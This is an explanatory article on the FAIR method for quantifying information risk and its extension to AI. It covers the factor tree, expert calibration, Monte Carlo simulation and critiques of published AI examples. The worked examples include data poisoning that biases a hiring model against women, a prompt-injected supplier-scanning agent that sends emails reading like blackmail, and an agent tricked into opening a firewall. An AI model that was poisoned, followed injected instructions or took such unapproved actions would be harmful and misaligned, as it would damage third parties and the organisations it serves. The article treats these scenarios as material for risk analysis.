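# Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as a method for quantifying AI risk

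## What does FAIR measure, and where did it come from?

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for quantifying the harm an organisation could suffer through its information and computer systems. An analyst estimates how often a particular kind of loss will probably happen and how large it will probably be, usually in money, and can break both estimates down into smaller ones. Jack Jones, then head of information security at the American insurer Nationwide, began work on FAIR in 2001. The Open Group, a consortium that publishes technology standards, maintains a version called Open FAIR. Most users apply FAIR to cyber risk, though its supporters have extended it to AI. Despite its name, FAIR is unrelated to factor analysis, the statistical technique for finding hidden variables behind correlated measurements.

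### The trouble with "high, medium, low"

Many security teams rate risks as high, medium or low, or score them from 1 to 5. These are ordinal scales, which rank risks without fixing the distance between them. The Open Group's Risk Analysis standard (O-RA) describes why arithmetic on such scores is unreliable. A 5 is probably not five times as severe as a 1, so multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score gives a number that means very little. Defining each level as a range causes another problem. If level 1 covers probabilities from 1 to 20 per cent and level 2 covers 21 to 40 per cent, an analyst's estimate of 15 to 35 per cent fits neither level.

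Three "medium" risks therefore can't be added together, and nobody can work out whether a $200,000 control that only turns a "high" into a "medium" is worth buying. In an interview for the FAIR Institute's *State of the FAIR Movement* (2024), Jones recalled facing this problem when a senior IT executive at Nationwide asked him how much risk the security budget would reduce, in financial terms. Jones suspected the man wanted to embarrass him, since the conventional wisdom was that nobody could quantify cyber risk. That afternoon he looked up "risk" in a dictionary and settled on "exposure to loss". He took exposure to mean the frequency or probability of bad events, and loss to mean their size. Then he kept asking what drives each of them.

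Analysts using FAIR can still convert their final estimate into a label. In an example scale from The Open Group, an average loss of between $1 million and just under $10 million a year counts as "high", so an analyst who estimates $4.5 million may report "high" to a board that wants a one-word rating. Management should approve the boundaries between labels, because they reflect how much loss the organisation will tolerate.

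### What counts as a risk

FAIR defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Neither a weak password nor "AI" is a risk in this sense, because frequency and magnitude apply to a scenario, which someone has to write down first. Linford's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* lists what the scenario should contain: a primary stakeholder, an asset, a threat agent, a threat event and a loss event. Jones told the FAIR Institute that the method works for a biased model or a chatbot's invented answers as well as for hacking, provided the analyst scopes the scenario carefully.

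For example, claims staff at an insurance company might paste customers' medical details into a public chatbot to summarise them. The asset is the customer files. The company is the primary stakeholder, the person or organisation that owns the asset or is accountable for it, and the analyst counts loss from its point of view. The staff are the threat agents, FAIR's term for anything whose action may cause harm, including storms, animals, software and well-meaning employees. Pasting the text is the threat event. The loss event occurs when the details reach the chatbot's provider, outside the company's control.

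The sum includes the customers' own distress only if it leads to a cost for the company, such as from a lawsuit. This limit matters far more when the harm falls on society at large. The Open Group's Risk Taxonomy standard (O-RT) restricts risk to losses, so gains such as the hours that staff save with the chatbot belong in a separate calculation.

The factors form a tree:

- Risk
  - Loss event frequency
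    - Threat event frequency
      - Contact frequency
      - Probability of action
    - Susceptibility
      - Threat capability
      - Resistance strength
  - Loss magnitude
    - Primary loss
    - Secondary loss
      - Secondary loss event frequency
      - Secondary loss magnitude

### How often: loss event frequency

Loss event frequency is how often, in a given period, a threat agent will probably inflict harm on the asset. Analysts can also state it as a probability. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) treats "once in 20 years" and "a 5 per cent chance in the next 12 months" as equivalent. For an event that can happen only once, The Open Group requires the probability form. The basic formula is short:

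Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Threat event frequency counts attempts or accidents, whether or not they do damage. A technician who trips over a server's power cord has caused a threat event, and it becomes a loss event only if the plug comes out. At the insurer, every paste of customer data counts as a threat event, including the ones a filter stops.

Analysts have to decide what counts as one event before they can estimate how often it happens. Jones complained to the FAIR Institute that security staff, asked how often their organisation faces phishing, will say hundreds or thousands of times a day. Much of that is ordinary spam or attempts on somebody's personal bank account. The real attacks arrive in campaigns of many emails each, and Jones would count the campaigns. The insurer could likewise count forty files pasted by an employee in one afternoon as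 one threat event or forty. Either works, as long as the estimate of loss per event uses the same unit.

One level further down, threat event frequency is contact frequency multiplied by the probability of action. Contact means that the threat agent is in a position to act. Here, that happens whenever a claims handler has a customer file open and can use a chatbot, which in this office is most of the working day. The probability of action is the chance that contact leads to an act. For a tornado that reaches a house, that chance is practically 100 per cent. For people, it depends on what they expect to gain, how much effort the act takes and how likely they think they are to get caught. All three factors make copying a file into a chatbot likely, because the summary is useful, copying takes seconds and few employees expect trouble. The Open Group also mentions "artificially intelligent" threat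 agents, but its example is malicious programs, which it regards as extensions of the people who made them.

Suppose staff have a file open beside a chatbot 50,000 times a year and paste from it one time in a thousand. Threat event frequency is then 50 a year. If the company's filter misses one paste in ten, susceptibility is 10 per cent and loss event frequency is five a year.

The Open Group classes an undetected intrusion as a threat event that becomes a loss event only on discovery, reasoning that an organisation suffers no material loss until somebody notices. By that logic, if someone pastes a secret and nobody ever finds out, the leak arguably never counts as a loss event. An analyst who wants to count all leaks, not just discovered ones, should specify that in the scenario.

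### The percentile scale

Susceptibility is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. Analysts can estimate it directly from the fraction of past threat events that did damage. They can also estimate it indirectly by comparing threat capability with resistance strength on FAIR's scale from 0 to 100.

The scale ranks threat agents against one another. An attacker at the 25th percentile has less skill and fewer resources than one at the 50th. Resistance strength is measured on the same scale, so a password with a resistance strength of 80 should defeat the weakest 80 per cent of attackers. Susceptibility is the probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength.

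A resistance strength of 80 means a susceptibility of 20 per cent only if the attacker is a random draw from all threat agents. If the attacker comes from a narrower group, which FAIR calls a threat community, susceptibility depends on where that group falls. In a community spread evenly between the 70th and 100th percentiles, two thirds of the members lie above 80, so susceptibility is about 67 per cent. For a community between the 50th and 75th percentiles, it is zero. The control's strength can also be estimated as a range. In an example from the FAIR Institute, a control rated between 70 and 90 repels every attacker below that range and fails against every attacker above it. Attackers within the range may or may not succeed.

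The scale's weakness is that nobody has a ranked list of the world's attackers. The Open Group compares resistance strength to the strength rating of a rope, but concedes that security controls have no unit as well defined as pounds per square inch. The FAIR Institute calls threat capability an abstract measurement, not an empirical one. The reference population can also shift. In one place The Open Group ranks threat agents within their own community, and in another it rates a password against attackers in general. Comparing threat capability with resistance strength only works if both refer to the same population.

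The scale is a poor fit for the insurer anyway. "Capability" would have to mean an employee's skill at getting around the filter, perhaps by retyping the text on a phone, whether or not the employee intends harm. Sending a few hundred dummy files through the filter and counting how many get through would be quicker and easier to defend than using the scale.

FAIR lets analysts take that kind of shortcut at any level of the tree, and The Open Group advises estimating at the highest level that is precise enough for the decision. With good records of past leaks, the insurer could estimate loss event frequency directly, without estimating the factors beneath it. The lower levels are useful when the company is choosing between controls, because different controls affect different factors. Blocking chatbot sites reduces contact frequency, telling staff that the company logs what they paste reduces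 the probability of action, and a better filter raises resistance strength. Going down a level can also help when two analysts disagree about a total, since they may find that they agree about its parts.

### How much: loss magnitude

Loss magnitude is the probable size of the loss from one loss event. Primary loss follows directly from the event. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions to it, such as customers leaving or a regulator opening a case. The Open Group calls these people secondary stakeholders and, once they react, treats them as new threat agents acting against the company's money and reputation.

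Secondary loss has its own frequency and magnitude. Despite its name, secondary loss event frequency is the percentage of loss events that provoke a reaction. If customers or regulators respond to one leak in five, it is 20 per cent. Secondary loss magnitude is the cost of those reactions. The FAIR Institute notes that primary losses are more certain than secondary losses but often smaller. Reactions can also intensify one another, and The Open Group cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002, as a case where they destroyed the organisation.

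FAIR sorts the costs on both sides into six forms of loss.

| Form of loss | What it covers | The chatbot leak |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Income or output lost while the organisation cannot work normally, including pay for idle staff | Claims slow down while the company suspends a shared system |
| Response | The cost of managing the event | Investigators, lawyers, letters to customers |
| Replacement | The cost of replacing an asset, or a dismissed employee | Hiring a new claims handler |
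| Fines and judgments | Penalties, damages and settlements | A privacy regulator's fine |
| Competitive advantage | Future business lost because the organisation's edge over rivals shrinks | Little here, but a lot if someone pastes the pricing model |
| Reputation | Future business lost because outsiders think less of the organisation | Customers switch insurer |

Productivity and replacement costs usually belong to primary loss. Fines, lost competitive advantage and damaged reputation usually belong to secondary loss, while response costs occur in both. Sorting losses this way mainly keeps analysts from forgetting a cost or counting it twice.

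The Open Group says that the factors behind loss frequency have fairly clean causal links, but those behind loss magnitude "defy simple calculation", so analysts generally add up the losses by type. Most information losses are small and a few are enormous, which makes a single figure misleading. FAIR therefore uses ranges, which often come from experts trained to give calibrated estimates, and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges.

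### From handwritten notes to two standards

Jones started at Nationwide in 2001, according to Kutler's *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk*, and then worked on the tree for years in handwritten notes. Jones says that even a rudimentary version cut his team's list of "high risk" issues by a factor of ten, though a shorter list doesn't prove that the right issues stayed on it.

A white paper followed in 2005, and senior people at The Open Group then approached Jones about an open standard. The consortium published the first O-RT in January 2009 and credits Jones and Alex Hutton, another security risk specialist, with contributions to the early versions. O-RA came out in October 2013. Jones also wrote a textbook with Jack Freund, a risk manager, which was first published in 2015. The second edition, Freund and Jones's *Measuring and Managing Information Risk* (2025), adds chapters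 on regulation and on automating assessments. In February 2016 Jones launched the FAIR Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the method, with support from RiskLens, a risk software company he had co-founded, so some of FAIR's most active advocates have had a commercial stake in it.

The Open Group reorganised both of its documents in 2020 and issued corrected editions, O-RT 3.0.1 and O-RA 2.0.1, in November 2021. In *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program*, Linford and Brouch (2025) announced newer editions, O-RT 3.1 and O-RA 2.1, in May 2025. These incorporate the governance function that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had added to its Cybersecurity Framework and make small consistency fixes, so the factor tree should be unaffected.

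The FAIR Institute issued its own standard, version 3.0 of the FAIR Model, on 15 January 2025. Tucker explained in *FAIR Standards Update* that several versions of the model were in circulation with different terms. Version 3.0 still appears to be the current edition. The FAIR Institute's *Building Out the FAIR CRM Framework* describes later work as building further standards around the model.

The two standards share the same tree and differ mostly in vocabulary. The Institute uses "susceptibility" for what The Open Group mainly calls "vulnerability", though The Open Group now accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym. Most security professionals use "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in a piece of software, but in FAIR it is a probability. The Institute also retired "difficulty", an older name for resistance strength.

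The Open Group and the FAIR Institute have a more fundamental difference over units. The Open Group defines loss magnitude as economic loss to the primary stakeholder, measured in currency. The FAIR Institute expects most users to work in money too, but it allows other measures, such as the probability that a mission fails, and its document does not define a primary stakeholder.

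## How does FAIR turn estimates into a loss figure?

After writing down a scenario, an analyst has to estimate values for factors in the tree. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* divides the work into five stages: scope the scenario, estimate how often the loss happens, estimate what it costs, combine the two, and test the effect of different controls. The estimates are ranges, which a computer uses to simulate the coming year thousands of times. The analyst then reads the average and percentile losses from the results.

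### Getting a range from an expert

The Open Group wants experts to give ranges that they believe have a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that it falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. A wide enough range will always contain the true value, but it may be too wide to use. For example, the wingspan of a Boeing 787 is certainly between 1 foot and 1,000 feet, but that range doesn't help someone build a hangar for it.

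Experts are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. In training, an expert starts with a deliberately absurdly wide range and narrows it until it is plausible. The expert then chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times in ten. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90 per cent confident in the range and should widen it, while one who prefers the range can narrow it. The Open Group credits the exercise to Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*.

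Splitting a hard question into easier ones also helps. A person who has no idea how many plays Shakespeare wrote might guess that he worked for 10 to 30 years and wrote one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. The true number is just under 40.

Even careful procedures leave experts overconfident. The Overcoming Bias blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes research in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess before rating their confidence. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80 per cent of the time did so 68.1 per cent of the time, which the researchers considered a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

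Training seems to improve estimates a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) describe a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. They found that the more challenging version of their training, which took under 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. They call the study exploratory, and football is an easy subject for this training because forecasters learn the score within days, whereas someone who estimates the size of a regulator's fine may wait years to learn the answer, or never learn it.

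### From ranges to simulated years

The analyst next chooses a probability curve for each range. A common choice is the PERT distribution, a smooth hump between the minimum and the maximum that peaks at the most likely value. The name comes from a project-planning technique of 1958. Its average is easy to work out by hand:

Average = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) ÷ 6

The Open Group suggests a uniform distribution, which is flat, when the analyst knows only the lowest and highest possible values, and a log-normal distribution when a few losses could be enormous. It also mentions the Poisson distribution for the number of attacks in a year. This distribution describes how a count varies by chance when the average rate is steady.

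FAIR combines the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. Multiplying all the minimums together and all the maximums together would exaggerate the spread, since the factors rarely all reach their extremes in the same year. For each simulated year, the software draws a number of threat events, a susceptibility and the costs per event, and multiplies them to get a yearly loss. If the analyst has estimated threat capability and resistance strength, the software draws pairs of values and calculates susceptibility as the share of pairs in which capability exceeds resistance.

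The average loss across a few thousand simulated years is the annual loss expectancy. In nine out of ten simulated years, the loss is below the 90th percentile. Many analysts also draw a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability of losing more than any chosen amount.

### A worked example: poisoning a ranking system

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, applies FAIR to an AI system that ranks people for selection, as an employer might rank job applicants. Cybercriminals break into the system's confidential data and alter it so that the system favours men over women, an attack known as data poisoning. The organisation's primary loss is working time, and its secondary loss is any fines for the privacy breach and the discrimination. The loss figure counts harm to the rejected women only through those fines.

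| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | PERT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat events per year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5.17 |
| Threat capability (percentile) | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Resistance strength (percentile) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Primary loss per event | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,167 |
| Share of events that lead to fines | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Fines per event, if any | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 | $8,333 |

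Simple arithmetic is enough to check the result. An average event costs $4,167 plus 80 per cent of $8,333, or about $10,833. Attackers can nearly always overcome the controls, so susceptibility is about 99.8 per cent. The expected loss is 5.17 × 0.998 × $10,833, or roughly $56,000 a year.

Enríquez simulated 1,000 years and got an average of $55,884, with a 10th percentile of $30,743 and a 90th percentile of $87,879. The close match to the hand calculation is partly luck, because an average over 1,000 such years can easily be off by $700. The Open Group's rule is that a result can't have more significant digits than its least precise input, so the analyst should report about $60,000.

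### One guess can decide the answer

Enríquez presents the inputs as an illustration and gives no data for them. Most could be wrong by a fair amount without changing the overall result much. For instance, if the true primary loss were double the estimate, the yearly total would rise by less than 40 per cent.

The expected loss depends heavily on the estimate of resistance strength. The published range means that the controls stop only the weakest 10 to 30 per cent of attackers. If a colleague rated the same controls at 60, 70 and 80, susceptibility would fall to 4.6 per cent, a loss event would happen about once in four years, and the expected loss would drop to about $2,600 a year. At 40, 50 and 60, attackers and controls would be evenly matched, and the expected loss would be $28,000 a year.

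A control that costs $20,000 a year and stops every attack would save far more than it costs if the published estimate is right, but would cost more than it saves if the colleague's is. Without a ranked list of attackers, nobody can tell which estimate is right. The scale is even harder to interpret because Enríquez counts both access controls and checks on the model's accuracy and robustness as resistance strength. It is unclear what it would mean for a model's accuracy to be at the 20th percentile of attackers.

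When analysts still disagree after discussing their assumptions, The Open Group recommends running the analysis both ways to see whether the difference matters. Here it clearly does. The organisation could hire testers to try to poison a copy of the system and count how often they succeed. This would estimate susceptibility directly, but only to attackers like the testers. If the low figure held up but depended on a single control, The Open Group recommends labelling the risk "fragile" to warn that the figure could rise if that control failed.

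### The same average with a different spread

The average also doesn't show how the software combined the draws, and Enríquez doesn't say. The simplest way is to draw one value for each factor and multiply them, which gives a standard deviation of roughly $21,600. The published 10th and 90th percentiles are about as far apart as this method would produce, so the software probably used something close to it.

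Multiplying in this way assumes that every event in a simulated year costs the same. It also ignores chance in the number of attacks. Even if an organisation knew that it faced five attacks a year on average, it might face two in one year and eight in another. A more realistic simulation would draw the number of events from a Poisson distribution and then draw each event's cost separately, including whether it leads to a fine. The average stays at $56,000, but the standard deviation rises to about $32,000 and the 90th percentile approaches $100,000. The Poisson count causes the increase. Drawing the costs separately would, by itself, narrow the spread slightly, because cheap events partly offset expensive ones.

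The method matters even more when losses are rare. With the colleague's stronger controls, the average loss is $2,600 under each of three methods, so a manager who sees only the average can't tell them apart. If the software multiplies each year's attacks by a susceptibility of 4.6 per cent, every year has a small loss and the 90th percentile is about $4,000. If it simulates individual events, roughly four years in five have no loss and the 90th percentile is around $12,000. Some software might instead compare capability with resistance just once per simulated year and apply the result to all of that year's attacks. More than 95 per cent of years would then have no loss, so the 90th percentile would be zero, but the few bad years would cost about $56,000 each.

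Enríquez's headline figure, a 95 per cent value at risk of $81,589, is also too low. A 95 per cent value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance, is the amount that annual losses should exceed in only one year out of 20. Enríquez found the extremes of the simulation unstable, discarded the lowest and highest 10 per cent of results, and took the 95th percentile of the rest. That is only the 86th percentile of the full results (10 + 0.95 × 80), which losses exceed in about one year out of seven. Simulating more years would have made the extremes more stable, with no need to discard them.

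### Are the inputs just guesses?

Critics of FAIR told Risk.net that its results can be no more reliable than its inputs. The resulting article, *Modelling cyber risk*, written before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, also quotes JP Morgan's head of information security, Rohan Amin, who called modelling the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". Some threats are inherently hard to estimate, such as attacks through flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

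The FAIR Institute answers that its standard doesn't require expert estimates. Analysts may use security logs, industry data or any other source, and may choose whichever distributions fit. This is true of the standard, but an analyst who has no data still has to guess. A better defence is that FAIR makes the guesses visible. Anyone who doubts the $56,000 can see that it depends on a resistance strength of 10 to 30 and dispute that range, whereas a "medium" rating may hide the same guess.

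In *MAGIC*, Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues (2022) try to replace the experts by calculating the frequency of incidents from security questionnaires. They use the answers to score an organisation's staff awareness, security maturity, system complexity and attractiveness to attackers, and a formula converts these scores into the probability that an attack succeeds. But much of the judgement moves into the formula. It multiplies the probability by 0.6 for the least attractive organisations and by 1 for the most attractive, and they offer these weights only as one possible choice.

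Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, estimate loss event frequency from incident records. Both work at Mnemonic, a Norwegian security company that monitors its clients' computers. They used 12 weeks of data on 110,924 machines in 23 organisations to train and test a machine-learning model that predicts which machines will appear in a security incident the following week. For each week they tested, they trained the model on all earlier weeks.

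The model gave a machine that went on to have an incident a higher risk score than one that didn't about 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy of 99.87 per cent means little, because incidents occurred in only 0.134 per cent of the weekly records, so predicting "no incident" every time would have scored about the same. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated on average, though one week was much worse than the others. The best predictor was whether the machine had been in an incident the week before.

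This is progress on estimating frequency in FAIR, at least for common incidents on well-monitored machines. Peters and Eian did not estimate the size of losses, and 12 weeks is too short to learn much about rare disasters. Some of the incidents may not have been confirmed break-ins. An employer worried about a poisoned ranking system has no comparable records.

### Independent factors and thin tails

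The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* assumes that the risk factors are "independently identically distributed". Independence is the important part, and it means that a high value for one factor doesn't make a high value for another more likely. "Identically" can't be meant literally, since a number of attacks and a fine in dollars don't follow the same distribution.

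The number of attacks and the cost per event are often related. Skilled attackers, for example, may get in more often and also stay hidden for longer, which raises the cost of each event. In Enríquez's example, if the two rose and fell together perfectly, the average loss would increase by only about 6 per cent, but the standard deviation would grow from $21,600 to nearly $30,000.

Assuming independence is more dangerous when an organisation combines many machines or scenarios, because one stolen administrator password can open all the machines at once. In Peters and Eian's data, the total number of affected machines varied far more than it would have if incidents struck machines independently. Their measure of excess variation was 37, compared with about 1 under independence. Correlations between individual pairs of machines were generally small, so checking a few pairs would probably have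 missed the problem.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn that FAIR in practice often uses bounded or thin-tailed distributions, which give very large losses little or no probability. Combined with assumed independence, this can understate the worst outcomes. In Enríquez's example, no event can cost more than $22,000 and no year can have more than ten events, so the simple multiplication gives a loss of over $220,000 zero probability. But European regulators can fine a large company up to 4 per cent of its annual turnover for a serious data protection breach. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, that is $40 million, almost 3,000 times the largest fine in the model.

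PERT can make this worse by treating an expert's maximum as an absolute limit. An expert trained to give 90 per cent ranges believes the true value has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the stated maximum. If the analyst enters that maximum into a PERT distribution, the software excludes the higher values that the expert considered possible.

Neither standard requires an analyst to do this. The analyst could use a log-normal distribution for fines, which would allow for a very large one, and keep the rest of the model. Modeling dependence takes more work. One way to do it is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which conditional probabilities show how each depends on others. In the poisoning example, a variable for the attacker's skill could affect both the chance of success and the time until discovery, so that break-ins and high costs tend to occur together.

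*Incorporating FAIR into Bayesian Network for Numerical Assessment of Loss Event Frequencies* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies a Bayesian network to attacks on smart electricity grids, to rank threats that FAIR's five frequency categories had grouped together. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Wang, Neil and Fenton, 2020) rebuilds FAIR's whole tree of factors as a Bayesian network. The existing version of FAIR it examines accepted only triangular distributions and saved computing time with stored results and approximations. The paper measures how far the results of that version and of the new network differ from those of a plain Monte Carlo simulation with one million samples.

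Both methods came close in ordinary cases, but the network was more accurate in several others, especially when loss event frequency had a long tail. Wang and colleagues also extended the network with a model of the steps in an attack, and used game theory to represent attackers who respond to the defender's choices.

Their benchmark was another calculation from the same inputs, so the test shows that the network does the arithmetic better, but not whether its forecasts match real losses. A network also takes more work to fill in. Instead of giving one range for susceptibility, people have to estimate it for each level of attacker skill and decide which variables influence which. Touzet and colleagues, who favour these networks for AI risk, acknowledge that the diagram of these influences is a strong assumption and hard to validate fully.

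## How is FAIR applied to an organisation's own use of AI?

The FAIR Institute has adapted the method to generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) and calls the result FAIR-AIR. Jacqueline Lebo, a risk adviser at the software company Safe Security, wrote its playbook. The playbook is undated, but Lebo (2024) described the same approach in *Maximizing Opportunities* on 2 January 2024. FAIR-AIR keeps the factor tree unchanged and adds a checklist for finding AI scenarios and a sequence of steps for getting from a scenario to a decision.

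### Five sources of risk and five steps

In *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, Lebo names five sources of risk. Staff may use AI tools without permission, which the playbook calls "shadow GenAI". The company may build its own large language model, host one, or use one that another firm manages. Attackers may use AI against the company. Brandon Sloane of Meta and Pankaj Goyal of the FAIR Institute had already presented these five at the Institute's 2023 conference, according to the Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk*.

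The five steps are to describe the context, scope the scenarios, quantify them, prioritise treatments and decide. In the shadow GenAI example, where an insurer's claims staff paste medical details into a chatbot, the insurer would first work out which staff handle sensitive files and why they want the chatbot. It would then write the leak as a scenario and estimate its frequency and cost. Next it would find the factor that most affects the estimate, perhaps the number of staff with access, and compare treatments such as a better filter or an approved chatbot.

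The playbook illustrates the third step with a 5 per cent chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot in the next year, causing $5 million of losses. The expected loss is therefore $250,000 a year. But the example gives no ranges, so a manager can't tell how uncertain the estimates are. If the analyst thought the chance lay between 1 and 10 per cent and the loss between $1 million and $20 million, the expected loss could be anything from $10,000 to $2 million, and a $100,000 filter might or might not be worth buying.

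### Dropbox, Rytr and a supplier-scanning agent

Taylor Maze and Tyler Britton, who worked on risk and security at the file-storage company Dropbox, presented a FAIR analysis of AI at the same 2023 conference. They used the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on AI risk to list risk categories, then turned these into scenarios, each with an attack chain, an asset and an impact. Maze concluded that AI is "really not that new or special", and the two urged analysts to ignore merely possible losses, such as robot overlords destroying the world, and focus on probable ones, such as a leak through ChatGPT.

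They suggested using help-desk tickets and records of user testing as data. They aimed for "directional accuracy" rather than precise numbers, which may be enough to rank scenarios but not to decide whether a particular control is worth its price. The FAIR Institute's *The Good News on AI Risk*, a summary of the talk, reports no loss figures. It shows that analysts can write AI scenarios in FAIR's terms, but not that they can estimate those scenarios well.

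Lebo takes nearly the opposite view in *What's New about Generative AI Risk?*, calling generative AI "a completely new and different risk". If someone adds a copyrighted picture to a stock library by mistake, staff can find and delete it, but if the picture goes into an image generator's training data, the company may have to retrain the model, which Lebo says could cost $1 million to $10 million. Both views use the same factors in the FAIR tree, but they differ on how much an analyst can learn from past incidents. At a 2024 FAIR Institute webinar, Arun Pamulapati of the data company Databricks said that 35 of the 55 risks in its AI security framework were novel.

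Lebo also applied FAIR-AIR to a legal dispute. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of giving its users the means to deceive consumers, because one of its tools wrote customer reviews. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. *New Case Study in AI Risk Quantification*, by Lebo and Wan, argues that FAIR-AIR could support the dissent by estimating how often the tool harmed people and what that harm cost.

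They don't make the estimate, and their only figure is hypothetical. They argue that if fewer than 1 per cent of Rytr's users reported problems, the claim of material harm would be weaker. But Rytr's users generate the reviews, and the victims of a fake review are the shoppers who read it. Those shoppers may never find out that it was fake, let alone which software wrote it.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr on 22 December 2025. Ferguson was chairman by then. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* objects that the complaint neither alleged that anyone had used the tool to create and post false reviews nor showed likely injury to consumers. It adds that the ban burdened AI innovation, contrary to the White House's AI Action Plan. The dissenters won on legal and policy grounds that did not require anyone to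 quantify the risk.

The FAIR Institute later published a white paper on AI from suppliers. Its summary, *Navigating the New Frontier*, sorts suppliers into three tiers so that the most critical ones, such as providers of large language models, are tested most closely. It also lists the losses to estimate, including fines, interrupted work and the cost of removing a compromised model. These fit FAIR's six forms of loss fairly easily, but the summary contains no worked figures.

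The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* imagines a company whose AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, scans 500 suppliers a day for security weaknesses and emails them its findings. One scan in 200 goes wrong because the agent invents something or is misled by a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in what it reads. The supplier then gets an email that sounds like a legal threat or blackmail. Each incident costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements, and the post puts the total at $6 million to $12 million a year.

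One failure in 200 scans means 2.5 bad emails a day, not the 2.5 a week given in the post. Legal costs alone would be $6.5 million to $32.5 million a year at the weekly rate, and $46 million to $228 million at the daily rate. No company would let such losses continue for a year, so the annual totals are unrealistic at either rate. The post's estimate also includes a payout for every bad email.

It then proposes $80,000 worth of controls, mainly a person who approves each email, and says these would cut the loss from $12 million to under $50,000. To do that, the controls would have to stop about 239 of every 240 bad emails. The post gives no evidence that they would, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of mostly harmless emails a day may well stop reading them closely.

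### Who is the threat agent when a model errs?

In Enríquez's poisoned ranking system, criminals were the threat agents, but many AI failures involve no attacker. FAIR allows for this because software can be a threat agent, but analysts don't agree on what to name as the agent in these cases. *A FAIR perspective on generative AI risks and frameworks*, from the search software company Elastic, lists "insufficient training data" and "complex queries" as the threats behind hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), although these are causes of error, not agents that act on an asset.

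The same system can also occupy different places in the tree. The FAIR Institute's *Manus AI Isn't the Risk, How You Use It Is* describes a company that lets Manus, an AI agent, change its firewall rules. If Manus mistakenly blocks legitimate traffic and takes the company offline, it is the threat agent and the loss follows directly. If it mistakenly opens the firewall to malicious traffic, an outsider still has to come through the gap, so the error is better treated as a fall in resistance strength. If an attacker tricks Manus into opening the gap, the attacker is the threat agent. The post lists possible losses for these cases but doesn't estimate them.

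Susceptibility is easier to estimate directly, as the share of wrong outputs that get through the organisation's checks and cost it money, because threat capability makes little sense for a model that isn't trying to get past anything.

A deeper difficulty is that an analyst using FAIR can only estimate the risk of scenarios that someone has thought to write down. Traditional risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft similarly assumes that engineers can broadly specify in advance how a system may fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls this assumption a poor fit for AI systems, particularly large language models working in open-ended environments, which can fail in ways that hide the error.

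### Counting prompts, drift and bias

Peters and Eian note that contact frequency and susceptibility are difficult to estimate even in ordinary security work. For a chatbot, contact frequency looks easy to estimate, because each prompt gives the model a chance to err. Suppose that a company's chatbot answers a million prompts a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and that one wrong answer in a thousand causes the company a loss. That makes 10,000 threat events and ten loss events a year. If only one wrong answer in ten thousand causes a loss, there is one loss event a year, and the company can't tell from its server logs which fraction is right.

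Errors also come in batches. A chatbot that gets the refund policy wrong may mislead everyone who asks about it, and thousands of wrong answers may lead to a single lawsuit. In the 2023 talk, Sloane described a related case, in which an AI system tells a joke that some people find offensive, and asked, "Is this a loss event to every person who sees it?" He called this an open question for FAIR's users. Analysts can avoid it by counting complaints or lawsuits, but they then have to predict how an audience will react.

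Gradual failures are even harder to count as events. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) describes drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes, as "a chronic condition rather than an acute attack", so it doesn't happen on a particular day. Bias can be hard to count too. The FTC barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system wrongly flagged women and people of colour as shoplifters. An analyst could count every wrongly flagged shopper, which might give thousands of events, or the FTC's intervention, which gives one.

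A company could define the loss event as the first audit in which the model's error rate for any group exceeds a preset limit. The cost would depend on how long the fault had lasted. This definition makes the event countable, but it also gives the company a reason not to audit, since without audits it would never record an event.

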